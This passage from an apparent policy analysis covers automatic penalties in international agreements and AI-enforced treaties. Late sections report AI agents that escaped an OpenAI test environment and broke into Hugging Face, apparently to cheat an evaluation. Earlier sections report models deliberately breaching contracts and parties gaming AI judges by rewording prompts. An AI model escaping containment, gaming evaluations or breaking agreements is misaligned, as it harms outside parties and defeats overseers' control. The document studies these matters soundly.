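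*How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) argues that states are more willing to sign environmental treaties when the notice period for withdrawal is relatively long. This makes sense if each government worries more about its partners leaving than about being stuck itself. Like a time lock, a notice period gives the other parties time to react.

These patterns show that governments think carefully about exits when they draft, but only particular cases can show whether they will carry out a penalty years later.

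### Reversing the veto on Iran

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in a deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. In return, the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions through Resolution 2231. The Western governments wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran broke the deal. An ordinary Council resolution to do so would have needed nine of fifteen votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members, so Russia or China could have blocked it.

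The Moscow Times (2015) reported that Samantha Power, then US ambassador to the UN, wanted a procedure that did not depend on Russian and Chinese support, because both countries had recently vetoed resolutions on Syria. President Obama told the public that the procedure could override Iran's objection and that "we don't need Russia or China in order for us to get that override", according to a briefing by FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that campaigned for restoring the sanctions.

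The drafters achieved this by changing the question on which the Council votes. The procedure, known as the snapback, has three steps:

1. Any country that takes part in the deal notifies the Council of "significant non-performance".
2. The Council votes on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted.
3. If no such resolution passes within 30 days, the old sanctions apply again.

A veto at the second step therefore brings the sanctions back. Galbraith (2015), in *The Security Council Resolution on the Iran Deal*, traces the idea to David Caron, a legal scholar who had complained of a "reverse veto". A resolution normally lasts until another one ends it, so any permanent member can keep it in force by vetoing its termination. Caron proposed that the Council include an easier way to end a resolution in its original text. Galbraith thought that such clauses could make resolutions easier to pass,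 though too many of them might make the Council's decisions unstable.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the snapback on 28 August 2025, before the right to use it expired on 18 October. They had offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed cooperation with nuclear inspectors, addressed concerns about its uranium stock and returned to serious negotiations. The British representative said that Iran had not done so.

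On 19 September, 4 members of the Security Council voted to continue sanctions relief for Iran, 9 voted against and 2 abstained, as the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records. The resolution was five votes short, so no veto was needed to block it. If the Council had instead voted on restoring the sanctions, the same nine governments would have been just enough to pass the resolution, but Russia and China would have vetoed it. A week later, a proposal to extend the relief failed by the same count, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The sanctions returned on 27 September.

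### Sanctions that some states do not recognise

Russia, China and Iran denied that the snapback had taken effect. Iran's ambassador said that his country "recognized no obligation to implement it", in remarks recorded in the United Nations' *UN / IRAN SNAPBACK*. Russia argued that the three European governments had lost the right to complain by breaking the deal themselves. Russia and China blamed the crisis on the United States, which had left the deal in 2018. They also held that every sanction had ended for good on 18 October 2025.

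Britain replied that a participant only has to notify the Council of what it believes to be a serious failure. That is a fair reading of the procedure, in which no one decides whether the complaint is true or whether the complainant has behaved well. A judge could have settled such objections, but adding one would also have given Russia and China a step they could block.

The drafters had reversed the veto for only one decision. Running the sanctions afterwards still required the ordinary procedures, which let opponents object. The sanctions committee needs a chair, but the members had not agreed on one by September 2026. In April, China and Russia rejected all eight candidates for the panel of experts that is supposed to investigate violations. On 17 September they vetoed a one-year extension of the panel's mandate, although 11 members voted for it (The National, *Russia and China veto US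 draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran*, 2026).

The quarrel has also disrupted unrelated Council business. According to the *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) from Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council, the quarrel delayed the monthly programme of work in March and prevented agreement on who would chair the Council's other committees. Meanwhile, the United States and Israel began attacking Iran in February 2026. A ceasefire followed in April, but by September negotiators still had not ended the war.

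Governments have to carry out UN sanctions through their own banks, ports and customs services, so those that consider the sanctions void can ignore them. A US government editorial published by VOA accuses Russia of supplying Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026, in breach of the restored sanctions. Russia holds that no embargo was in force, while Britain insists that the sanctions bind every UN member. On 1 October the United States proposed a new multilateral body to monitor them, according to *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (Massoud, 2026).

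The snapback thus took legal effect automatically, at least according to the governments that accept it, but it did not make states comply automatically. It still gave governments that wanted to enforce the sanctions a legal basis that Russia and China could not take away, because lifting the sanctions again would need an ordinary resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. Security Council Report considers a settlement between Iran and the United States, endorsed by the Council, the most effective way out.

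Since 1995, members of the World Trade Organization have automatically adopted a ruling in a trade dispute unless every member, including the winner, objects. The losing government therefore cannot block a ruling by itself, but any member can block the appointment of appeal judges. The United States did this, and since December 2019 the appeals body has been unable to hear cases. A government that loses can now prevent a ruling from being adopted by appealing to a body that has no judges.

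### Fines for European deficits

The European Union had also reversed its voting rule on penalties, four years before the Iran deal. Its members are supposed to keep their budget deficits below 3% of GDP. In 2003 finance ministers suspended the procedure against France and Germany, which were both over the limit, and few people afterwards believed the penalties would be imposed. In 2011, during the euro crisis, the Union changed the rule for countries that use the euro. If ministers found that a country had failed to act on its deficit, the European Commission, the Union's executive, would recommend a fine, normally 0.2% of GDP. The fine would stand unless a qualified majority of ministers voted against it within ten days. Previously, a fine had needed a qualified majority in favour.

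The first test came in July 2016, when ministers found that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to cut their deficits. The standard fines would have been about €2.2 billion for Spain and €360 million for Portugal. The rules also let the Commission recommend a smaller fine, or none, in exceptional economic circumstances or after a reasoned request from the country. Both governments made such requests, citing their reforms and weak economies. The Commission recommended no fine, and the ministers accepted this in August.

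The reversed vote made it hard for ministers to block a fine, but it did not limit the Commission's choice of amount. The Commission may have been right to be lenient, since a large fine would have increased the deficits it was meant to punish. Both countries later brought their deficits below 3%, but economic recovery helped, so this doesn't show that leniency worked. The episode does suggest that the fine was too large for anyone to want to impose. Rosendorff and Milner warn against this mistake of setting the cost of escape too high.

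A smaller penalty did go through in 2015, when ministers fined Spain about €19 million for misreporting spending in the region of Valencia. The offence was also different, since misreporting looks like cheating, while a high deficit may be bad luck. The Union seems to have concluded that smaller fines are easier to impose. Its 2024 reform replaced the 0.2% fine with one of up to 0.05% of GDP every six months, which can grow if the country still does not act.

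### Automatic cuts in the United States

In the Budget Control Act of August 2011, the US Congress gave a committee of both parties until November to find at least $1.2 trillion in savings over ten years. If the committee failed, automatic cuts of about $109 billion a year would follow, split equally between defence and other spending. Congress intended the cuts to be so unpleasant to both parties that neither would let them happen, but the committee still failed to find the savings.

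Congress postponed the cuts by two months and reduced the first year's amount, but they took effect on 1 March 2013 and removed about $85 billion. Most defence programmes lost close to 8% and many domestic ones about 5%. Social Security pensions and some other programmes were exempt from the start.

Some groups got relief quickly. Later in March, Congress gave the food safety service extra money to avoid putting meat inspectors on unpaid leave. In April the aviation authority put air traffic controllers on unpaid leave, which delayed flights. Within about a week, Congress passed a law letting the authority use other funds to keep them at work. Poor families whose children lost places in Head Start, a preschool programme, had to wait until the following year's budget.

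Congress then raised the spending limits four times, each time for two years:

| Law passed in | Years covered | Spending limits raised by about |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 2014–15 | $63 billion |
| 2015 | 2016–17 | $80 billion |
| 2018 | 2018–19 | $300 billion |
| 2019 | 2020–21 | $320 billion |

The last two laws gave back more than the automatic reductions had taken. Still, the cuts did reduce spending. The amount that Congress sets each year fell from about $1.35 trillion in 2011 to $1.17 trillion in 2015, though the winding down of two wars accounts for part of the drop. One automatic cut, a 2% reduction in Medicare payments to doctors and hospitals, outlived the rest because Congress kept extending it to help pay for relief elsewhere.

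### Who could undo the penalty

In all three cases, the penalty applied unless people acted to stop it, but how much they had to do varied considerably.

| Penalty | Who could undo or soften it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| European fines | The Commission, by recommending zero | The fines never took effect |
| US spending cuts | Both houses of Congress and the president, by statute | The cuts took effect, and Congress later relaxed them |
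| UN sanctions on Iran | The Security Council, with no veto; in practice, each government within its own borders | The sanctions returned in law, and some states ignore them |

The penalty that was easiest to cancel never took effect, and the one that could be cancelled only by a new law lasted for a while. Three cases that also differ in other ways can't establish a rule, but they are consistent with the idea that how hard a penalty is to cancel matters more than whether it is called automatic. None of the penalties was fully automated. People decided whether Iran had failed to meet its obligations and whether Spain had acted, and people also had to freeze the assets or collect the money.

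An automated system for the European fines might have taken 0.2% of GDP from a government's account as soon as the Union published a deficit above the target. It would have treated large and small countries alike. Germany and France would have paid in 2003 under such a system, and later governments would have had good reason to expect the rule to be enforced. But Portugal's 2015 deficit of 4.4% of GDP included about 1.4 points for rescuing a bank, Banif, in December. The system would have counted the rescue as overspending unless its programmers had anticipated such cases. It would also have relied on figures that governments help to produce and can misreport, as Greece had done by understating its deficits for years.

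Fully automated enforcement of the American cuts would have kept the controllers on furlough until the programmed cuts ended. It would also have delivered the savings on schedule, and the committee of 2011 might have tried harder if its members had known that no later Congress could ease the cuts. The pandemic is the best argument against automation. In 2020 Congress spent trillions of dollars outside the limits by designating the money as emergency spending, as the Act allowed. A program that counted only dollars would have blocked this, while one that accepted the label would have been open to abuse, because Congress had used a similar label for overseas military operations to get ordinary defence spending past the limits.

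If the world's payment networks and ports had run on software that froze Iranian money once the 30 days had passed, Russia and China could not have ignored the sanctions, and the argument about committee chairs would hardly have mattered. But the same software would probably have run five years earlier. In August 2020, two years after leaving the deal, the United States tried to trigger the snapback, arguing that Resolution 2231 still named it as a participant. A program that checked the complainant against the list in the resolution would have accepted the complaint, but thirteen of the Council's fifteen members objected, and nearly every government ignored the American claim that the sanctions were back.

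Whether this freedom to ignore a penalty is a defect depends on the case. In 2025 it weakened sanctions that most of the Council supported, but in 2020 it stopped one government from imposing sanctions that most of the Council opposed. Software could tell the two cases apart only if its programmers had decided in advance whether a state that leaves a deal keeps its rights under it, and the drafters had not clearly settled that in 2015.

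A hardware ruleset would remove the last of these freedoms, because the chip would block a forbidden computation without any action by a ministry. It could also make governments less willing to sign. Russia and China voted for Resolution 2231 although, as The Moscow Times noted at the time, they traditionally dislike automatic measures. They may have done so because each still expected to decide what its own banks and arms exporters would do. Two blocs negotiating over locked chips could not expect such control, so they would have to put their right to object into the procedure for changing the rules.

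## Whether AI can fill the gaps in an agreement

Resolution 2231 did not settle whether a country that left the Iran deal could still trigger the snapback. Its drafters could have foreseen the question, and an AI system that checked the text line by line might have raised it. If AI could find and close every gap of this kind, rigid enforcement would do little harm. In the invented figures for the two blocs, being able to revise the cap on training runs is worth 190 × *q*, where *q* is the chance of a case the negotiators did not foresee. If AI cut *q* from 10% to 1%, that value would fall from 19 to 1.9, and the blocs might reasonably prefer a locked cap.

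How much AI could reduce *q* depends on why the gaps exist. Some terms cost too much to write, some events are hard to foresee, and some facts are impossible to prove to whoever enforces the agreement. AI might also deal with gaps after the agreement is written, by interpreting a vague term or negotiating a new one.

### Cheaper drafting

Thompson (2024), in *AI and the law*, models the drafting decision with a man called Quincy who wants to buy a used van. Quincy can pay a lawyer to add terms to the contract, such as a right to a new battery if the old one dies within 30 days. The first terms cover the most likely and most expensive problems, so each additional term saves him less in later disputes. Each one also costs more to write, because the lawyer covers the obvious cases first. Quincy stops when another term would cost as much as it saves, which leaves gaps in the contract.

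AI makes contract terms cheaper to write, which favours a fuller contract, but it also makes lawsuits cheaper, so Quincy has less reason to settle everything in advance. Thompson concludes that the contract could end up either more complete or less complete.

Suppose a contract covers a share *x* of the possible cases. Covering slightly more saves *b* × (1 − *x*) in disputes and costs *c* × *x* in drafting, for constants *b* and *c*. The saving and the cost cancel out when *x* = *b*/(*b* + *c*).

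| | *b* | *c* | Share of cases covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Drafting costs halve | 100 | 50 | 67% |
| Drafting and dispute costs both halve | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Drafting costs halve, dispute costs fall by three quarters | 25 | 50 | 33% |
| Drafting costs fall by 95% | 100 | 5 | 95% |

The contract becomes complete only if drafting costs nothing. Thompson expects more complete contracts in commercial property and large infrastructure projects, where any delay is expensive, and less complete ones in commodity trading. The actual size of the two effects is unclear, and he assumes for simplicity that they are about equal.

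The two blocs are more like the infrastructure project, because they have no court whose services could become cheaper and a case the agreement misses could be disastrous. Thompson does not discuss treaties, but his reasoning suggests that AI would lead the blocs to write a much longer agreement.

Parties may leave gaps in a contract even when drafting is cheap. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja et al., 2026) introduces ContractSim, a test in which a customer and a caterer negotiate a contract in ordinary English and then carry it out over 11 weeks. Ingredient prices vary, food spoils and deliveries arrive short. Three models (Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol) played both roles in every pairing, in six versions of the test with different amounts of chance.

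The models reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. The researchers calculated that about 15% of the resulting contracts would not benefit both sides if both kept to them. When little or no chance was involved, both sides gained on average in all nine pairings of models. In the two most uncertain versions, both sides gained on average in only three pairings in one and seven in the other. A simple program that opens with a high demand and lowers it as the deadline approaches generally got better contracts than the models, and its advantage grew with the uncertainty.

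The models did not write clauses for events such as a short delivery unless the researchers told them to. Even then, the clauses did little to make the contracts more complete or easier to keep. This is discouraging because everything that could happen in the game was foreseeable. The caterer knew the exact odds of every shortage, and writing another clause took the models almost no effort.

### Technology that nobody understands yet

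A more capable model could probably list many emergencies that human negotiators would miss. Turning that list into rules for a chip is harder, because the drafters need to know which computations would be dangerous and have a measurable sign that distinguishes them from harmless ones. That sign also has to stay reliable as researchers invent new methods.

Aarne and Petrie point out that a ruleset enforced entirely on the chip would need a program that can decide whether any given computation is dangerous, using only what the chip can measure. They doubt this is fully feasible, partly because the rules would govern technology that its own developers do not yet fully understand. An AI drafter that learned from existing research would have the same difficulty, since it can't list the risks of a training method that nobody has invented.

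Some rules avoid the problem by permitting only what people already understand. For example, a chip could run only a fixed list of approved models, require a licence that someone has to renew, or block a few types of dangerous biological data that a simple detector can recognise. These rules are checkable, but each unforeseen case leads to a refusal or a request to whoever issues the licence.

Other rules would measure safety indirectly. Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring developers to use a set amount of computing power to supervise each AI system they deploy. A chip could check the amount, though the developer could still waste it on poor supervision. A rule could also require each model to pass a test for deceptive behaviour. To work without human judges, the test would have to withstand developers trying to cheat, and such a test would be difficult to build.

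Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest a compromise. The chips would block a few especially dangerous kinds of training outright, and states would share verifiable test results for other powerful models. People would still have to decide what to do about a worrying result.

### Facts that a chip cannot prove

A skilled drafter could define "defensive" research in great detail, but whether a project fit the definition would still depend on what people did with the result after the computation finished. Aarne and Petrie give the simpler example of a drone. It would be hard for a chip to detect that it was controlling a drone, and harder to detect whether the drone was dropping packages or bombs.

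Thompson argues that AI is unlikely to reduce the cost of verifying what happened or of enforcing a right, because its strength is producing text. He may underestimate how much AI can help with verification. It can search logs and shipping records much faster than inspectors can, and special hardware can create records that a rival has reason to believe. Suppose a model in one bloc tries to cheat on its safety tests. If that bloc merely announces this, its rival may suspect a trick to slow it down. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a data centre that routinely keeps verifiable records could prove the incident happened.

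This works because everything relevant happened inside the data centre. The same records can't establish who attacked the power grids, or what a government intends to do with a model after training. Better AI analysis of intelligence reports might persuade one government, but the other would still have to trust the reports.

Someone outside the chip could supply the missing context by certifying that a particular training run is defensive. Aarne and Petrie observe that the certifier would have considerable power, since it could in effect decide which computations go ahead. The blocs might prefer to give the job to an AI model, on the assumption that it would apply the same standard to both.

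### AI as interpreter

Suppose the agreement allows training above the cap "where reasonably necessary to defend against an attack", and a language model applies this phrase whenever a bloc asks for an exception. The drafters would no longer have to describe each emergency. This is useful only if the model gives similar answers in similar cases and neither side can manipulate it.

Models are fairly consistent when asked exactly the same question again. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) ran 12 models five times on the same material. The verdicts, none of which concerned contracts, agreed at least 95.5% of the time for every combination of model and instructions.

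Changing the wording causes more trouble. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) put 138 invented insurance disputes to 15 models. In one, a sculptor's policy covers damage from a sudden flow of water from an "internal source", and a cracked bathtub full of paint leaks through her floor. Only 17% of ordinary readers thought the policy covered this, but GPT-4 strongly favoured paying the claim.

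The researchers put each dispute to the models in nine wordings. For example, they reversed "yes or no" or asked whether the model agreed that the policy did *not* cover the loss. All nine wordings produced the same verdict in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. For one large Llama model, switching from "do you agree that he is covered" to "do you agree that he is not covered" changed the share of verdicts in favour of cover by about 45 percentage points.

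That headline figure makes the best model look worse than it was. In 125 of the 138 disputes, GPT-4 gave the same verdict for at least seven of the nine wordings. Some wordings, such as asking whether one disagrees that he is not covered, confuse people too. With the simplest wording, GPT-4's answers could predict the majority view of ordinary readers in 83% of disputes, compared with 61% for always choosing "covered". However, calibrating that prediction required the readers' answers.

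The models are also several generations old, and the researchers deliberately focused on ones with little training beyond the basic stages. Newer models may be much more robust. Two hostile governments would need to test whether the model they planned to use was robust, with questions about attacks and training runs.

The researchers warn of "prompt shopping", in which a party tries different wordings until it gets the verdict it wants. If each new wording had an independent 5% chance of changing a verdict, a party that tried 50 would have about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. A human judge hears a case once, but a government with a copy of the model could test different wordings in private for months. The agreement could fix the wording of the question, but each bloc would still choose how to describe the facts.

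A panel of several models would not necessarily solve this. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three human examiners and 26 AI judges marked essays from the Thai bar examination. Where the marking rules did not specify how to judge the reasoning, the human examiners split between two coherent readings, but none of the AI judges produced the minority one, whatever their size, maker or price. Marking essays is a different task from interpreting a treaty, but both can involve cases where the text gives no answer. If the two blocs read a clause differently, a unanimous panel of models might only show that the models share a bias towards one reading.

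In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association and its international division launched a service in which AI drafts decisions in construction disputes between two parties who submit only documents (AAA-ICDR, 2025). Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, describes it as the first tool from a major arbitration institution that generates awards, and reports that the association trained it on more than 1,500 past construction awards.

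According to AAA-ICDR's *AI Arbitrator* website, both parties have to opt in to the service. They check the AI's summaries of their arguments, and the AI then analyses the issues and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and issues the final decision. The association reports, based on its own early figures, that cases finish 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less. The parties never see the draft, so they can't tell how often the arbitrator departs from it.

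This service is far from automated enforcement, because a person can still reject the AI's reasoning. Similar training material would also be hard to assemble for an AI treaty, because there is no set of 1,500 decided disputes about emergency training runs.

### Who would hold the discretion

Unlike a chip that counts operations, a model that interprets a vague standard can treat a new case differently from the old ones, so it restores some of the discretion that automation removed. That discretion belongs partly to the people who chose the model's training data and partly to whoever can update it. If one bloc trained the model, its rival would have reason to fear a hidden preference that affected the model's decisions only in an important case.

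The blocs could train a model together, or each could supply its own and require both models to approve an exception. Using separate models protects each side from the other's model, but it also gives each side a veto, as requiring both governments' signatures does. A jointly trained model avoids the veto, but the governments would have to agree on how it should decide, which would mean settling many of the questions they had hoped to leave open. They would also need to decide who could replace the model as conditions changed.

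Human judges have biases too, and governments choose them with those biases in mind. But a judge gives reasons, can question both sides and usually shares some customs with the people whose agreement she interprets. *JusticeAxis* (2026) tests AI judgment in criminal cases by scoring models against reference judgments written by lawyers. It treats rigid application of rules and discretion without proper grounds as opposite failures. The paper describes its system as support for a decision, not as a court. An AI treaty would at first have no comparable set of accepted judgments, so its parties would struggle to show that a model's answer was wrong.

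### Programs that can renegotiate

AI might be more useful in helping the parties agree on new terms than in deciding what the old ones mean. Suppose both governments want to lift the cap for one large training run, but each wants the run to take place in its own data centres. The invented payoffs are:

| Where the run takes place | Bloc A | Bloc B |
|---|---|---|
| Bloc A | 3 | 1 |
| Bloc B | 1 | 3 |
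| A neutral site | 1 | 1 |
| Nowhere, because they disagree | 0 | 0 |

This is a version of the Scheduling Game, in which two AI assistants arrange a meeting, from *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024). In a program game, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing.

A stubborn program always chooses its own site. A flexible one does the same unless it detects that the other program is stubborn, and then it gives way. Suppose Bloc A thinks its rival will submit the flexible program with probability *r* and the stubborn one with probability 1 − *r*. Submitting the stubborn program is then worth 3*r* to Bloc A. Submitting the flexible one is worth 1 − *r*, because two flexible programs each choose their own site and get nothing. Bloc A therefore does better with the stubborn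 program if *r* is above 1/4. If both governments reach this conclusion, both submit stubborn programs and the chips stay locked, even though each government wants the run.

DiGiovanni and colleagues add a renegotiation step to each program:

1. The program works out what the two original programs would do.
2. If both programs have a renegotiation step, and both steps name the same outcome that is better for at least one side and worse for neither, they choose that outcome.
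3. Otherwise, the program does what it would have done anyway.

If both programs select the neutral site whenever they would otherwise disagree, each bloc gets 1 instead of 0. A government that adds this step is no worse off if its rival's program lacks it, because the original program then applies.

The result assumes that the other side does not punish a program for being willing to renegotiate. A rival could take that willingness as weakness and make tougher demands. DiGiovanni and colleagues consider such a response implausible when the new step changes nothing for a program that does not renegotiate.

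The two sides could also fail to name the same compromise, so each program can offer a set of outcomes it would accept. Bloc A's program might accept its own site and any outcome that is no better for either bloc than that site. If Bloc B's program does the same for its site, the best outcome that both programs accept gives each bloc 1. Under somewhat stronger assumptions, DiGiovanni and colleagues show that players will prefer programs that guarantee each of them at least the lowest payoff it would get in any efficient outcome, which here is also 1. They show too that renegotiation can't guarantee more than this.

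These programs keep the original commitment unless both parties can do better, which seems to give both sides of the debate what they want. But the method assumes everyone knows what each outcome is worth to each player. In an unforeseen emergency, the programs would have no payoffs for the new options, so the governments would have to describe and value them first. The method can prevent a deadlock over known options, but it doesn't fill the gap in the agreement. It also needs programs that can read each other exactly, and DiGiovanni and colleagues leave less ideal conditions to later research. A government would learn little about how a language model bargains by reading the billions of numbers inside it, although the government could practise against a copy.

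### Whether AI agents keep their contracts

Governments might still use language models to carry out an agreement and deal with small problems as they arise. The second half of ContractSim tested whether models keep to a contract when nothing enforces it. Sajja and colleagues generated 180 new contracts for this test rather than using those the models had negotiated. They paired each model with programs that behaved in known ways, for a total of 4,860 games.

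Against a partner that kept its side of the contract, the models broke theirs in 16% to 90% of games. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when it played the customer. It typically refused to make the last payment after receiving all the food, which earned it about 6% more than a program that kept to the contract as long as its partner did. Among the caterers, Claude Opus 5 was the first to breach in 42% of games, GPT-5.6 Sol in 29% and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 16%.

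The models broke easy contracts about as often as hard ones, so difficulty doesn't explain these rates. A preliminary analysis of their reasoning classed 94% of the customers' breaches and 56% of the caterers' as deliberate. The models had been told only to maximise their own payoff. When the researchers told them not to breach first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, the breach rate fell to between 3% and 13%. The agents also earned less, which gives their owners a reason to leave out such instructions.

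The game did not allow the parties to communicate or renegotiate after signing, which may explain some of the breaches. In one game, Claude Opus 5 stopped delivering food because the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of continuing. Two human firms might have agreed on a higher price at that point. Renegotiation would not have helped the caterers whose customers refused to pay for food they had already received.

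A government could tell its own agents to keep an agreement, but it could not be sure what instructions its rival had given. So even if AI made the negotiations much easier, each bloc would still want locks or some way to verify what the other was doing.

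## Whether people can intervene in time

Rapid progress in AI gives both sides of the debate over locked agreements an argument. A cap on training runs goes out of date sooner, so the two blocs have to revise it more often. A bloc that breaks the cap also benefits sooner, so each day people spend deciding how to respond does more harm to its rival. Governments have months or years to revise a rule before it stops working, but somebody has to stop a breach within hours or days to prevent the damage.

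### How fast a compute threshold ages

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. If that pace holds, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations when the blocs sign will need about 3.5 × 10²⁵ a year later and 4.4 × 10²⁴ after three years. A cap of 5 × 10²⁵ would prohibit training the model at first but allow it within a year.

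In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) list algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of checking such an agreement. They add that a future agreement may have to cover running finished models, or the later training that refines them. The blocs would then need to change both the limit and what the chips count.

Treaties change at very different speeds. Parties to the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, can vote to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, and the change binds every party about six months after notification. The Chemical Weapons Convention did not list Novichok, a type of nerve agent, when attackers used it in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. Members voted to add it in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020, more than two years after the attack. The Doha Amendment, which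 extended the Kyoto climate treaty to cover 2013 to 2020, needed ratification by three quarters of the parties and entered into force on the last day of that period.

| Change | Time taken | Operations needed for the same model would fall by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol adjustment, after notification | 6 months | 1.7 |
| Novichok, from the attack to the new list | 27 months | 10 |
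| Doha Amendment, from adoption to force | 8 years | about 4,100 |

An eight-month halving time can't be reliably extrapolated over eight years, and even over 27 months Epoch's range implies a reduction by a factor of anywhere from about 4 to 42. Still, only the Montreal procedure looks fast enough for a cap on computation, and it works because the parties agreed in advance that they could adjust a number without going back to their parliaments.

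The Novichok case also shows how a general ban can fill gaps in a specific rule as it becomes outdated. The Chemical Weapons Convention already banned the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not it was on a list. The lists mainly determined what members had to declare and what inspectors could check. An AI treaty could likewise combine a numerical limit with a general ban, although a chip could enforce only the limit.

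### A draft treaty with a yearly review

The draft treaty in Miotti (2023), *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*, bans AI systems that took more than 10²⁴ operations to develop and requires states to regulate those above 10²¹. It also bans human-level AI, however little computation it needs. The most powerful systems of 2024 had used about 10²⁵ operations, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), so the treaty would have outlawed systems that people were already using.

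The draft treaty acknowledges that dangerous systems will need less computation over time, and member states would meet at least once a year to review the cap. At Epoch's rate, the computation needed for a given model would fall by a factor of 2.8 between annual meetings. A new international agency would adjust the numbers, but the treaty only obliges states to negotiate in good faith about creating it. Until the agency exists, members can discuss changes but have no voting rule for making them. The draft also has no amendment procedure, and under the general law of treaties an amendment doesn't bind a member that rejects it.

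The agreement's emergency provisions are all for stopping things. Each state must develop and regularly test a plan for halting dangerous AI development, and the leaders have a hotline. During the attack on power grids, the two governments could use the hotline to agree on a larger training run, but there is no quick procedure for permitting it. A state that wanted to leave would have to wait six months.

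Aarne and Petrie are less worried about ageing. The discoveries that make small training runs more capable usually help large ones too, so whoever has the most computing power should stay ahead and can use that lead to build defences. They conclude that the limit in an agreement can move with the frontier and need not stay fixed. This is persuasive when someone is allowed to train at the frontier, but under a cap that binds both blocs, neither can build the stronger defensive model, and an outsider with unlocked chips and better algorithms catches up.

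They also want states to keep renegotiating which chips need locks, because a country that can make its own chips could stop fitting them. US export controls give some idea of how quickly one government can revise such rules. Washington restricted sales of AI chips to China in October 2022, and Nvidia soon designed versions that fell just outside the limits. The government closed that gap in October 2023, a year after the first restrictions, and it had no treaty partner to persuade.

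### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Wasil and colleagues want verification to give "early and reliable" warning, before a cheating state gains a meaningful advantage. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident shows how long people took to react when the company responsible had no wish to hide. The times below are in UTC and come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

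| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert. On-call staff link it to the test and advise that stopping it is not required |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI discovers that agents have taken over an internal service, rebuilds it and resumes testing |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the public internet through the rebuilt service |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Hugging Face's systems first leak confidential data |
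| 13 July, 00:54 | Agents carry out the last large theft of data from Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A new alert reaches OpenAI |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI's staff begin to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the two cases, informs Hugging Face and starts containment |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly names its own models |
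| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the unreleased model mainly responsible and its variants, including a leftover version on the 29th |

Automation could most clearly have shortened the last interval before the runs stopped. OpenAI stopped the first run more than five and a half hours after the alert of 19 July, and in that time the agents gained control of more of its systems. A program triggered by the alert could have suspended the test within minutes.

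An automatic pause on 27 June might have prevented more, but this is less certain. Staff investigated the service in early July and repaired the weaknesses they found, yet the agents then found another way out. A pause would have helped only if the reviewers had understood what they were seeing. OpenAI accepts that some signals could have prompted an earlier response. One team had noticed agents reaching the internet without permission as early as May.

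About 76 hours passed between the agents' escape on 8 July and the first leak from Hugging Face. Cutting the connection at once would have prevented the intrusion. But OpenAI's list of key events shows no alert that day, and an automated system can't cut a connection in response to something it hasn't detected.

The intrusion ran over a weekend. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, the attack ended two days after Hugging Face detected it. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face said that it had since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder "in minutes, any day of the week". Faster alerts are a simple way to shorten the response time while keeping a human involved.

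Automation would have done little to identify the attacker. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data were safe. Three days later OpenAI staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had left on an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials and had seen the same account in its own investigation. The two companies could make this match only by sharing evidence. Axios reported on 20 July that Hugging Face still had not publicly named an attacker (*Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach*, 2026). By then Hugging Face had reported the case to the police, and The Record could not establish whether it would withdraw the complaint (*OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

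Those days would be much more dangerous between two rival blocs. A government whose hospitals were under attack might blame its rival before anyone had compared evidence, and it would have to guess at the motive. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the whole intrusion was, for the agent, "an attempt to cheat the evaluation". Nobody could yet identify the culprit on 16 July, so an automatic penalty could not have been correctly directed that day.

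### Why most alarms would be false

OpenAI tested an automatic review system on records of the incident and reports that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. To judge such a system, one also needs to know how often it flags harmless work.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an agreement covers 1,000 data centres and a sensor checks each one daily. The sensor raises a false alarm once in 100,000 checks. A real breach happens once in ten years, and the sensor catches nine breaches in ten.

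- False alarms: 1,000 × 365 ÷ 100,000 = 3.65 a year
- Real breaches caught: 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 a year

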